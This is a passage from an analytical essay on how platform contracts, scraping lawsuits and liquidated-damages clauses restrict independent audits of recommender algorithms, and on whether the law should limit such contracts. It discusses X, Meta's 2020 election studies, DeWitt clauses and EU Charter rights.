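X lost another scraping case in May 2024, against Bright Data, a data seller that Meta had also sued. Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) attributes the defeat partly to copyright. Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law displaces conflicting state law. In the United States, copyright is federal law and contract law is mostly state law.

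X's users keep the copyright in their posts, and X has only a licence to use them. X tried to use its contract to stop Bright Data from copying and selling those posts. The judge held that enforcing the contract this way would give X a private form of copyright over material that belonged to its users or to nobody, and would upset the balance Congress had struck between owners and the public. For example, copyright law allows some copying as fair use, but X's ban had no such exception.

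In *Ryanair v PR Aviation*, Ryanair was free to restrict use of its data by contract because it had no right in the data, whereas in *Bright Data* the platform's lack of a copyright counted against it. An American researcher who copies public posts therefore has an argument that a European researcher lacks, but Europe has research exceptions that don't exist in the United States.

Pre-emption applies to bans on copying and reusing content, so it is little help against claims about false registration details or overloaded servers. Other American courts have allowed contract claims over copying to proceed, and a ruling by one trial judge in California doesn't bind them.

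### Laws against suits meant to silence speech

Many US states have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public matters. In California a defendant can ask the court to strike such a claim at the start. The defendant must show that the claim arises from protected speech or related activity, and the company must then show that it will probably win. If it can't, it pays the defendant's legal fees. CCDH used this law when X sued it, and the court struck X's contract claim and dismissed the case.

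The state where a case is heard makes a big difference. X's current terms send disputes with users outside Europe to Texas courts under Texas law. In October 2026, X added that these disputes go to arbitration if those courts can't be used. Texas has a law against SLAPPs, but the federal appeals court that covers Texas held in 2019 that it doesn't apply in federal court. The CCDH and Bright Data rulings came from California, so a Texas judge could decide otherwise.

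The EU adopted a directive against such suits in 2024, and member states had until May 2026 to implement it. In cross-border cases, it lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early and make the company pay the costs. Courts can also refuse to enforce a judgment from an abusive suit outside the EU. This would matter to a European university that a platform sued in Texas, although a plausible contract claim may not be "manifestly unfounded".

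### X's fixed price for viewing a million posts

In November 2024, less than eight months after losing to CCDH, X added a clause that sets damages in advance. The Knight Institute (2024) thought the change was related to the ruling, since a company that fixes a sum by contract doesn't have to prove what it lost.

ConductAtlas' *Liquidated Damages for Excessive Post Access* reproduces the clause in X's terms that was in force before October 2026. The clause applies to anyone who violates the terms or who induces or knowingly facilitates a violation. They owe the company $15,000 per million posts (€15,000 for users in the EU and the UK) for "requesting, viewing, or accessing" more than a million posts in any 24-hour period. ConductAtlas lists the same threshold and dollar amount for the terms that took effect on 9 October 2026.

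If an American research group with X accounts runs a scraper that requests 3.5 million posts in one day, the simplest calculation, at $15,000 per million posts, is that it owes $52,500. But the clause is ambiguous. The group would owe $45,000 if only complete millions count, or $37,500 if the charge covers only posts above the first million. Courts often read an ambiguous standard term against the company that wrote it, which favours the lowest figure.

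Liability under this clause depends more on the speed of collection than on the total number of posts. If the same scraper collected the 3.5 million posts over four days, at 875,000 a day, its operator would owe nothing under the clause. Running it at full speed for ten days would cost $525,000 on the simplest calculation.

Few studies of recommendations would approach the threshold. At the rate of the TikTok audit that ran accounts for an hour a day, sixty accounts would see about 7,100 videos a day in total. The clause poses more risk to a large data-donation study. If 1,500 volunteers using a plug-in each viewed 1,000 posts in a day, they would view 1.5 million in total, and X could argue that the researchers had knowingly facilitated all of it. The researchers could reply that the threshold applies to each person separately, which fits the idea of one user making excessive demands on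 the service.

#### Whether a court would uphold it

Under Texas law, a court enforces a fixed sum if the harm was hard to estimate when the parties made the contract and the sum was a reasonable forecast of it. If the sum is far higher than the actual loss, the court can treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The clause states that the amount is a reasonable estimate and "not a penalty", but that description doesn't bind the court.

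X can fairly argue that the harm from scraping is hard to measure, because it includes server costs, lost sales of data and risks to users' privacy. The amount is harder to defend. In 2023, according to Brown and colleagues, X charged $5,000 a month for access to one million posts and $42,000 for 50 million, or $840 per million. The damages in the clause are three times the first rate and about 18 times the second. X could say that nobody would pay for the API unless damages exceeded the price, but that is an argument for deterrence, which is the purpose of a penalty.

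The clause also sets the same amount for every kind of breach. As worded, it might require someone who broke an unrelated rule and then viewed the posts through normal channels to pay as much as someone who overloaded X's servers. A court might still enforce it against a company that copies posts to resell them, since X loses a potential sale. A court has less reason to enforce it against a research group whose requests cost X very little.

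X's European terms specify Irish law, and Irish courts also refuse to enforce penalties and ask whether the sum is a genuine estimate of the loss. EU law gives volunteers who are consumers extra protection by listing disproportionately high compensation among the terms that may be unfair. If the DSA gives a qualified researcher a right to scrape, the collection is not a violation that could trigger the clause.

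### How terms stop studies before a company objects

A ban in a company's terms of use can stop research even if the company never sends a legal threat, because ethics boards, journals and funders may refuse to approve, publish or fund a study that breaks it. The European Commission preliminarily found that X's ban had this effect on ethics boards and journals (X decision, recital 365).

The evidence cited for this finding is thin. One researcher told the Commission in March 2024 that he was reluctant to scrape X because ethics boards hesitate to approve projects that violate platforms' terms. An expert said X dissuaded researchers from scraping, and one applicant for X's API wrote that the platform prohibited scraping. None of the three mentioned a journal. Still, the finding is consistent with the scholarly associations' advice to members not to breach terms of use, and with the journal's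 wish for a platform to confirm its permission.

Funders can have the same effect. In *Platforms vs. PhDs*, from the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, the institute's director, Rebekah Tromble, supports legal protection for researchers who scrape in ways that respect privacy. But she explained that the institute couldn't fund scraping-based tools at the time because of its obligations to its university and its own funders. If an institute whose director supports such protection couldn't fund these tools, a general research funder probably won't either.

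These bodies have reason to be careful, since a university may have to defend a lawsuit. But an ethics board that rejects a study only because it breaches a contract treats the company's interests as if they were a participant's welfare. It would be better for the board to assess the risks to people and for the university's lawyers to assess the contract. The lawyers would then have to decide whether the contract's ban is enforceable. Boards often avoid that question by accepting the company's wording.

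### Answering a letter about the sixty accounts

Suppose that on the sixth day of the weight-loss study the video platform suspends 40 of the team's 60 test accounts. A week later its lawyers write to the professor in charge. They cite the bans on automated collection and false details, and demand that the team stop within 14 days, delete its data and sign a promise never to collect data from the platform again.

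The professor should send the letter to the university's lawyers and sign nothing yet. A signed promise would be a new contract, and it could bind the team even where the original terms didn't. The team also shouldn't delete anything before it gets legal advice. Its records may be the only proof of what the accounts did, and in the United States a court can punish a party that destroys evidence after learning that a lawsuit is likely. If the files contain personal data that the team had no right to collect, the team should tell the lawyers at once.

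The team then has several choices, some of which it can combine.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and delete the data | It lowers the risk for a group that can't afford a defence, as AlgorithmWatch concluded | Nobody can check the findings, and the company's claim remains untested |
| Pause, keep the data and negotiate | The team gets time for advice and can fix a real privacy problem | An election or other event under study may pass |
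| Change the method or accept the company's data | This may remove the company's objection and cover more users | The company may control what the team sees |
| Continue and reply with legal arguments | In the EU, the mining exception and the DSA give a qualified team good arguments | The company can suspend more accounts, and US law is riskier after a letter |
| Go to a regulator or the press | Facebook withdrew its FTC argument within days of announcing the NYU ban | The regulator may not settle the dispute, and publicity may end negotiations |
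| Defend a lawsuit | CCDH won in the trial court without a trial | More than two and a half years later, the appeal is apparently still undecided |

In this study, the team would do best to pause and then reply. It should address the recording of videos and the invented birthdays separately, because its position on the recordings is much stronger. The team could offer to open no more accounts under false details during talks, but refuse to delete the recordings and state the legal grounds for keeping them. It could also propose that the company supply the figures by registered age and gender, which would reduce the need for new test accounts.

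Users in the EU can challenge a suspension through a platform's complaints process, but that helps little here. The team would have to complain on behalf of forty fictitious users, and the company could answer each complaint by asking for proof of age.

The team can still analyse the data it collected before the suspensions. It should use only the five full days when all sixty accounts were running, because the platform's detection system may have caught one group more often than another. If the system removed 18 of the girls' accounts and only 9 of the boys', the remaining accounts would no longer allow a fair comparison.

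## Assessing what stays unknown when research is blocked

A study that stops after a lawyer's letter, or never starts because an ethics board objects, leaves a question open. How much that matters depends on who else could answer it. Platforms know relevant things that their users, regulators and the public don't, which economists call information asymmetry. Closing this gap for one group doesn't necessarily close it for the others.

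### Why individual explanations don't add up to public knowledge

A user doesn't know why a platform recommended a particular video, and a regulator doesn't know whether the company does what the law requires. The public doesn't know what the platform shows to the whole population, so it can't judge the effect on an election or on teenagers' health.

Even if every user received a full and accurate explanation of their own feed, nobody would know whether girls get more dieting videos than boys until someone collected and compared the explanations.

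Older media made that comparison easy. According to Bodo and colleagues, circulation figures and the names of owners and advertisers were mostly public or easy to find. Companies such as Nielsen and GfK, and national statistics offices, regularly surveyed representative samples of the audience. If a respondent had watched the eight o'clock news, researchers could find out what that person had seen. They can't do the same for someone who reports spending an hour on TikTok, because that hour could have contained almost anything.

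The paper also compares personalised media with banking, which has always been opaque. Even an accurate bank statement doesn't show a depositor whether the bank would survive a crisis. Governments therefore introduced disclosure duties, independent audits and stress tests, which examine the whole bank. Bodo and colleagues expected in 2017 that personalised media would lack such tools for the foreseeable future. In the EU, the DSA has since required very large platforms to assess their systemic risks and pay for an independent audit every year, but it has no equivalent of a stress test in which every company must answer the same question.

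### A data set that left out half the users

Company data seems the obvious way to fill the gap in what the public knows, since the company can count all its users. In its best-known attempt, Facebook shared a data set through Social Science One, a research consortium set up after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The data set covered links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times since January 2017, and included how many people viewed, clicked and shared each one.

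The view counts made the Facebook data unusually valuable. Rossi, Giglietto and Marino explain in *Cracking Open the European Newsfeed* (2023) that platforms rarely disclose view counts, so researchers often estimate exposure from likes and shares. Using the data for Germany, France and Italy, they found that untrustworthy sites supplied a growing percentage of links between 2019 and 2022, but that views of those sites didn't grow with it. A researcher with only link counts would have reported that the problem was getting worse.

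Facebook had accidentally left users with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its American users, out of the US data. (Bak-Coleman and colleagues mistakenly say that the users left out were those with known preferences.) According to Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, researchers had used the data for about two years. Facebook told them that the data for other countries didn't appear to be inaccurate.

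Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the data with figures on popular posts that Facebook had published in August 2021. Facebook acknowledged the error in September. Researchers said they had lost months of work and that doctoral degrees were at risk, as Smith (2021) reports in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*.

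The error made Facebook look worse than it was. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data. The correction lowered the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 from 10% to 7%. Both figures were far above the 2.5% they found in a representative Nielsen sample. The remaining difference came from the 100-share threshold. Among links that people view, fake news is more likely to be shared publicly, so more of it passes the threshold. When the team limited the Nielsen sample to links in Facebook's data set, the share of clicks going to fake news in that sample rose to 7%.

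The threshold also distorts comparisons over time. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* compares 46 countries from 2017 to 2021 and finds that the monthly volumes of links, shares and comments followed nearly identical paths despite very different national circumstances. The paper attributes this to changes in how Facebook ranked posts. If a ranking change cuts a link's public shares from 120 to 90, the link disappears from the data, even though thousands of people may have seen it. A researcher could easily mistake that disappearance for a change in what people wanted to share.

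Giglietto and the Nielsen comparison each checked part of this data set, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues go too far when they write that nobody could verify it against any other data. But Giglietto's check was possible only because Facebook had happened to publish a second set of figures.

Correct figures can mislead if the company chooses what to count. Facebook's public report on popular content ranked websites by how many people saw them at least once. The Markup, a news organisation, collected feeds from a panel of volunteers and found a similar top 20 when it counted the same way. When it counted every appearance in the feed instead, many sensationalist news and opinion sites appeared more often than mainstream news (*How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content*, 2021). In a ranking by people reached, a site that 200 people see thirty times each falls below one that 1,000 people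 see once. The panel was tiny compared with Facebook's 220 million US users, but without it outsiders could not have seen what Facebook's measure left out.

### The Meta-assisted studies of the 2020 election

Experiments raise a further problem because the company controls the system under study while they run. For the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, Meta's researchers worked with 17 outside academics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the academics received no pay from the project, that their lead authors controlled the analysis and the text, and that Meta couldn't block publication. But Meta wrote the code that prepared the raw platform data, and the academics reviewed it, according to another paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

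Two of the experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, with users who had agreed to take part. In the first, led by Andrew Guess, some users got a feed in reverse chronological order while a control group kept Facebook's ranking algorithm. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed contained much more content from untrustworthy sources but had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

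The second experiment, by Nyhan and colleagues, covered 23,377 users. It reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Eight measures of political attitudes showed no detectable change, and the study was large enough to rule out all but small effects.

#### Sixty-three temporary changes

During these months, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit misinformation about the election. As Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), this meant that for at least part of the first experiment, the control group didn't see Facebook's usual feed. Guess's team had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using the Social Science One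 data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021.

The lower period overlapped with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency measures cut the untrustworthy share by 24% on those days and didn't affect the chronological feed, Facebook's usual algorithm would have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of the published 41%. This estimate is rough, and the true number could be quite different, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and Bagchi and colleagues compared periods, not randomly chosen groups.

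The original researchers replied that their results concerned the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and that their conclusions stood. They added that they had warned in the paper that a different ranking system might produce different results. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but a reader who doesn't know about the emergency measures can't tell how unusual the tested algorithm was.

Whether Meta hid the changes is less clear. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been forthcoming. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had publicly announced that it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers hadn't discussed the subject widely. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to fitting factories with air filters only while somebody measures their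 pollution. The comparison suggests that Meta intended to mislead, which nobody has shown. Meta had an obvious reason to act during a disputed election, and the effect outlasted the experiment by more than two months.

#### Who chose the questions

Wagner called the studies rigorous and transparent but described the academics' position as "independence by permission". He said Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no large effects and pushed to finish those papers first, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*. A company can influence public debate by affecting which papers are finished first, even if it doesn't change their results.

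Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to the statistical standards. In another of the project's experiments, people who left Facebook before the election were slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The result was significant on its own (p = 0.015) but not after the team corrected for testing many outcomes (p = 0.076). Meta's research on Facebook's benefits for well-being had accepted any p-value below 0.1. The correction is good practice, so the objection applies more to the looser standard for benefits than to the election study.

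The dispute was still going on in late 2025. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected the charge that they and their colleagues had let Meta control how the studies coded variables, though they agreed that companies have too much power over data access. The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that studies relying on a platform's own classifiers are hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Nyhan and colleagues did disclose that they used Facebook's internal classifier to estimate users' politics, which lets readers judge the method but doesn't let outsiders run the classifier.

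Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) partly answer the critics in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, a newer paper from the project. Their experiment cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70%, far more than the 24% at issue, and still found no measurable effect on the outcomes tested. The emergency measures therefore seem unlikely to have hidden a large short-term effect of misinformation on attitudes. The experiment can't rule out effects that build up over years of use, and the paper appeared nearly six years after the election it studied.

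### What closing the APIs cost

When Twitter ended free academic access in 2023, it also deactivated developer accounts opened under the old policy. Brown and colleagues, citing the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, write that this stalled numerous projects. A precise count would be hard to get. A survey of affected researchers mostly reaches people with a loss to report and misses students who never proposed a Twitter study because the data cost too much. It can also overstate the damage if it counts projects that moved to another platform as lost.

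The number of abandoned Twitter studies would be a poor measure of what the public lost. Twitter data was overrepresented in social media research because access was free, according to Internet Policy Review's *Can we fix access to platform data?*, yet only 23% of Americans used the platform, by the figure Nyhan and colleagues cite. Losing the API also did far more damage to research on hate speech and disinformation campaigns than to audits of ranking, which had never had much official data to work with.

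CrowdTangle closed less than three months before the 2024 US election. Bagchi and colleagues had used the Social Science One data to detect the drop in 2020. In September 2024, they noted that Facebook had not updated that data since 2022, so nobody could use it to check for a similar change in 2024.

These examples may make Meta look worse than its competitors because it shared more data, and outsiders can't find errors in data that a company never releases. Giglietto and Marino (2026) write in *Beyond the share button* that no other major social media company has given researchers a dedicated data set for the period they studied, which included the 2020 election.

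The British communications regulator Ofcom concluded in *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services* (2025) that reduced access can obscure risks and leave harms unaddressed. Smart Data Research UK's *Written evidence to the House of Commons Science Innovation and Technology Committee* (2026) adds that policymakers want evidence on whether under-16s should have access to social media, but researchers can hardly produce it under current conditions. Smart Data Research UK funds work on data access, so it has an interest in this argument, and neither document measures how much more data would improve policy. Still, without that evidence, Parliament could ban something harmless or permit something harmful.

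### What leaks, lawsuits, regulators and audits supply

The public can still learn something when outside research is blocked. Some of Meta's internal research has become public, including a finding that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image issues saw in their feeds, against 3.3% for other teenagers. Outsiders would struggle to make this comparison because they would need both the teenagers' feeds and information about how the teenagers felt. The two percentages don't show whether the feeds caused the teenagers' worries or the worries led them to the content. Meta is now sharing data about teenage users with four selected labs, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the labs aren't allowed to ask which content the teenagers saw. The labs therefore can't follow up on the finding.

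Leaks can reveal only research that somebody inside the company has done. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, for example about children using virtual reality headsets. If that is true, there may be no results to leak. The employees also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm, and Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Leaks have also led companies to restrict collaboration with researchers, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments to Ofcom on Researcher Access* (2025).

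Official inquiries can force companies to disclose facts they wouldn't volunteer. Bagchi and colleagues learned of the emergency measures partly from the congressional investigation into the attack on the US Capitol. But the investigators wanted to explain the attack, not to correct an experiment, and the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

Lawsuits are also a limited substitute for research. Claimants can obtain internal documents, but their lawyers look for proof of a legal claim, and a settlement can end the case before a trial tests that proof. In 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers as part of a multi-billion-dollar settlement. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to establish independently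 whether such measures work. A study would be needed to find out whether teenagers with a time limit sleep more or switch to another app.

Regulators have stronger powers than researchers. Under the DSA, the European Commission can demand internal data and require a company to explain how its recommender works. But it must also protect confidential information, so what it learns can remain unknown to the public. The text of the X decision, for instance, became public only when a US congressional committee posted a copy.

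The DSA's annual audits check whether a company meets its legal duties. The company chooses and pays the auditor, subject to legal conditions on independence, and may remove confidential information from the published report. An auditor can establish that a platform has assessed risks to minors and taken measures against them without measuring what 16-year-olds see. A yearly audit may also miss a change that lasts a few weeks.

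### The weight-loss question without the study

Suppose the university team gives in to the platform's letter, deletes its recordings and stops its research. A 16-year-old girl can still ask the platform for her own data and count the weight-loss videos in her viewing history. If they make up 12% of it, she cannot tell whether that is unusual.

The Commission could demand the totals by registered age and gender, but it would first need a reason to ask about weight-loss videos in particular. A few days of results from test accounts might have provided that reason.

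The company may not know the answer either, because it can hold all the records without ever having made the comparison. If so, an employee has no memo to leak, a court has no report to order the company to hand over, and an auditor may find nothing on the subject in the company's risk assessment. The recordings the team deleted may have been the only measurement anyone had made.

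## Weighing the case for limiting freedom of contract

When a platform's terms stop a study, parents, voters and regulators also go without its findings, even though only the company and the researcher are parties to the contract. Courts normally enforce a contract without considering how it affects anyone else. Whether the law should make an exception for research depends on how strong the reasons for one are and how much it would harm users and companies.

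### When outsiders pay for an agreement to stay silent

Software companies were using contracts to stop unwelcome measurements long before social media existed. In 1982 the computer scientist David DeWitt published a study comparing the speed of several database programs, and Oracle's was very slow. DeWitt later told eWeek that Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison had phoned DeWitt's department head and demanded that the university fire DeWitt. The university refused. According to Wheeler's *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal*, Oracle then banned its customers from publishing benchmarks (measurements of a program's performance) without its approval. Other vendors copied the ban, which became known as the DeWitt clause.

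A customer who accepts a DeWitt clause usually gives up little, because few customers want to publish benchmarks. The people who lose most are those still deciding which database to buy. The argument from third-party effects generalises this:

1. Two parties can agree to a ban that costs neither of them much.
2. People outside the contract lose information that they need.
3. Neither party has a reason to take that loss into account.
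4. Therefore, the parties' consent is not enough to justify enforcing the ban.

*The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) quotes a version of this argument by the legal scholar David McGowan. He argues that most buyers would rationally accept a ban on reverse engineering, so making them consent more carefully would add costs and change nothing. But when they all accept it, the public gets fewer products that build on earlier ones. Similarly, millions of people can each promise not to scrape a video platform without losing anything themselves, but if they all keep the promise, nobody can compare their feeds.

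The second premise needs a limit, since almost every confidentiality agreement withholds information from someone. The loss has to be serious and hard to remedy in another way. For research on algorithms, the evidence of such losses consists of individual cases, and nobody has measured the total. The third parties in McGowan's argument are also future software buyers, whereas here they are citizens who want to know what a platform shows to children. The analogy still seems sound, because in both situations the people who bear the loss have no say in the contract.

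Third-party effects can also count in favour of a ban on research. Someone whose comments end up in a researcher's files didn't agree to the research either. The argument therefore shows that the law must take account of people outside the contract, but it doesn't settle what the law should do.

### Terms that nobody negotiated

People usually defend freedom of contract by arguing that everyone may choose their own obligations. A platform's users choose only whether to join. If choosing one's obligations is what makes a contract worth respecting, the platform's standard terms deserve less respect than negotiated terms.

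Taken alone, this reasoning would cast doubt on nearly every contract that consumers sign, including many that serve them well. Standard terms spare both sides from bargaining. McGowan's point also suggests that bargaining wouldn't remove the bans, since most users would accept them for a trivial benefit or none.

Researchers have a stronger complaint than ordinary customers do. Customers who dislike one company's terms can often buy from a competitor, and the threat of losing them gives companies some reason to offer fair terms. Researchers can't switch in the same way, because studying YouTube won't show them what TikTok recommends to teenagers.

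Samuelson and Scotchmer believe that the case for refusing to enforce bans on reverse engineering is strongest for mass-market software and weakest for agreements negotiated by sophisticated firms. A similar distinction makes sense for research. If a university negotiates access to a company's test results and promises to keep the technical details secret, the company may have shared them only because of that promise. A law that voided such promises would probably leave the next university with no data. The lack of bargaining therefore helps more in deciding which contracts a limit should cover than in justifying the limit.

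### What the law already overrides

Under EU law, a contract already can't stop a lawful user of a program from studying it, or a research organisation from text mining. Under the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, an employer's contract can't remove the protection of a worker who properly reports certain breaches of EU law. The argument from consistency is that auditing an algorithm is similar to these activities and the law should treat similar cases alike, so contracts shouldn't be able to block audits either.

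The analogy between decompiling software and auditing an algorithm is open to dispute. According to Samuelson and Scotchmer, the EU protected decompilation mainly so that software companies would license the information rivals needed to make compatible programs. That rationale concerns competition, and an audit doesn't produce a compatible program. A list of specific exceptions can also suggest that legislators meant to leave everything else to contract, as X argued about scraping.

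#### Contracts that forbid reviews

American law on product reviews is a closer comparison. Network Associates, which sold McAfee anti-virus software, forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent, and invoked the ban against an online magazine that had compared six firewall programs. In January 2003, a New York court ordered the company to stop using the clause. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) describes the ruling as narrow because the judge relied on the clause's deceptive wording. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* reads it as also making the clause unenforceable, though without explaining why.

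Vendors defended such clauses as a way to prevent misleading tests of outdated versions. Network Associates later addressed this concern with a milder clause, in which it asked testers to check with the company that they had the current version. A platform worried about flawed audits could likewise ask to comment on the results before publication, without having the power to forbid publication.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model law built on freedom of contract, generally presumed software licences to be enforceable. Even so, a 2002 amendment to its official text made an exception for terms that stop end users from lawfully discussing generally available software in public. Only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the Act by 2003.

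The U.S. *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* went much further. It voids any standard term that forbids or penalises an individual customer's review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of a company's goods, services or conduct. It also makes offering such a contract unlawful and lets the FTC and state attorneys general take action, so a company can't safely keep a void clause in its terms to frighten people who don't know the law. In *Specifically Regulating Standardized Contracting* (2021), the software lawyer Kyle Mitchell writes that the Act brings to mind the DeWitt clause in database licences.

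The Act covers only terms that a company imposes on individuals while selling or leasing goods or services. A free social network could argue that it sells nothing to its users, and a university that signs as an organisation isn't an individual. X sells API access, so an individual developer who couldn't negotiate the terms might use the Act to challenge X's ban on publishing findings about rule-breaking content. But the Act lets companies forbid the disclosure of trade secrets, and its protection for what customers say doesn't extend to how they collect their evidence.

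That makes it a good precedent for voiding bans on publication and a weaker one for bans on scraping. The difference matters less for algorithms than for most products, because assessing a recommender requires many feeds, whereas a diner can review a restaurant after one meal. A ban on collecting those feeds therefore prevents the assessment almost as effectively as a ban on publishing it.

### Rights on both sides of the EU Charter

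The fundamental rights argument starts with Articles 11 and 13 of the EU Charter, which protect freedom of information and scientific research. If contractual bans seriously restrict these freedoms, and the company's own rights don't outweigh them, legislators should limit the bans.

The company's rights are in Articles 16 and 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business. The Charter's official explanations, which an Advocate General of the CJEU quoted in a 2012 opinion, confirm that this includes freedom of contract. Article 17 protects lawfully acquired possessions. A platform can invoke it for its servers and any intellectual property it owns.

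The CJEU weighed these rights in *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), a case about televised football. Sky Österreich had bought exclusive television rights, but an EU directive let other broadcasters show short extracts in news programmes and pay no more than the direct cost of access to the signal. Sky argued that this violated its rights as a business and an owner. The court upheld the directive, and Courthouse News quotes its conclusion that legislators could give priority to "public access to information over contractual freedom".

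Sky's property claim failed because Sky signed its contract in August 2009, about 20 months after the directive took effect, and so could not rely on an acquired legal position (the CJEU judgment, paragraph 39). A platform whose terms predate a new research law might have a better claim. But platforms revise their terms often, and legislators could apply the law only to research that begins after it takes effect.

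The ruling allows the EU to limit freedom of contract for the sake of public information but doesn't require it to. The Charter is addressed mainly to EU institutions and to governments applying EU law, so a researcher can't normally get out of a promise to a private company by citing Article 13. The directive also covered only short news extracts from events of high public interest, so a right for defined research projects would resemble it more closely than a right for anybody to copy a platform.

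It is uncertain how much Article 13 adds to Article 11. Eurac Research notes that, under the Charter, research "shall be free of constraint" whereas academic freedom need only "be respected", and that some doubt whether Article 13 matters much in practice. Geiger and Jütte go further and derive a fundamental "right to research" from European and international human rights law. Senftleben, Szkalej and colleagues (2025) also start from fundamental rights in *Towards a European Research Freedom Act*, which names contracts that override research freedoms as an obstacle and proposes a mandatory, open-ended research exemption. These scholars write about copyright, where the opposing interest is usually a publisher's income. On a social network, users' privacy, which the Charter also protects, is at stake as well.

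### What a limit could cost users and companies

An objection justifies rejecting any limit on freedom of contract only if it applies even to careful studies by honest researchers. If it applies only to careless or dishonest projects, legislators can address it by adding a condition that excludes those projects.

#### Users' privacy and Cambridge Analytica

Companies often cite Cambridge Analytica as a warning against letting outsiders collect data. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a lecturer at Cambridge University, set up a private company that collected Facebook data for the political consultancy. *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's 2019 ruling by Phillips, sets out facts that Cambridge Analytica didn't contest. Kogan's company used a survey app, and participants received a few dollars each. The app used Facebook's own API to take data from 250,000 to 270,000 American users and from 50 to 65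 million of their friends, who had never used the app. Half the participants had at first refused to share their data. The survey then promised not to download names or other identifying information, but the app collected users' Facebook IDs.

The data came through an official Facebook channel, not scraping, and a contract already limited its use. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reported in *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update* that Facebook's policy had ruled out commercial uses, and it questioned whether Facebook had checked compliance properly. In May 2014 Facebook rejected an application Kogan made with university credentials, but let the existing app keep running under the old rules for another year. The FTC later imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for deceiving users about their control over their data. Facebook also paid a British fine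 of £500,000 without admitting liability, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Imposes Maximum Fine on Facebook for Compromising User Data*.

The scandal is therefore weak evidence that a scraping ban protects users, but good evidence that an academic title can hide a commercial project and that research can expose people who never agreed to take part. Companies can also fairly say that they can suspend an account within hours, while a regulator may take years to act.

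A limit on contracts would leave data protection law in force, and legislators could require researchers to store data securely and be independent of commercial interests. Bodo and colleagues, who favour more research, accept that advancing knowledge doesn't by itself justify breaking privacy rules. Privacy is a sufficient reason to reject a right for anyone to scrape personal data for any purpose, but not a narrower right for researchers who protect the people in their data.

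#### Manipulation of the ranking

A seller of diet pills who knew exactly how a platform ranks videos could design spam to reach more teenagers. Bodo and colleagues acknowledge that publishing an algorithm's full code can help people abuse it, and that even Reddit kept some code secret for this reason.

The law sometimes allows such risks. Samuelson and Scotchmer describe a locksmith who published a book of key codes for a brand of tubular locks. A US appeals court lifted a ban on the book because locksmiths had worked out the codes lawfully while serving their customers. The case shows that trade-secret law allowed publication, but it doesn't show that publication was wise, since a burglar could presumably have used the book too.

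Most audits don't help spammers, because they report what an algorithm shows and not how to exploit it. When a finding would help them, the researcher can withhold the exact figures or give the company time to fix the weakness before publication. This risk is a reason to set conditions on publishing technical details, but not to forbid the measurement.

#### Server costs

A badly written scraper can slow a website or even take it offline (Ang, 2021, *The Web Scraper's World of Copyright Exceptions and Contractual Overrides*). The standard precaution is to pause between requests. A scraper that waits five seconds between requests makes at most 17,280 a day, which would add little to a large platform's load. Sixty test accounts that each watch for an hour a day add about as much load as sixty ordinary viewers.

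Urman and colleagues report that Christian Sandvig compares algorithm audits with older audits of discrimination. In one American study from the early 1970s, pairs of observers posed as couples looking for a flat. Landlords told about 80% of the white couples, but less than half of the minority couples, that flats were available. Those landlords spent working time on people who would never rent from them, whereas a platform's computers respond to an audit automatically. Small websites have less spare capacity, so a limit on freedom of contract should take account of the load a study causes. For very large platforms, server costs justify only limits on how fast researchers send requests.

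#### Rivals posing as researchers

A competitor could fund a friendly academic or set up an institute to collect data that the competitor could not lawfully take itself. Kogan's use of university credentials shows that this fear is reasonable. Urman and colleagues also warn against assuming that researchers always act for the good of society.

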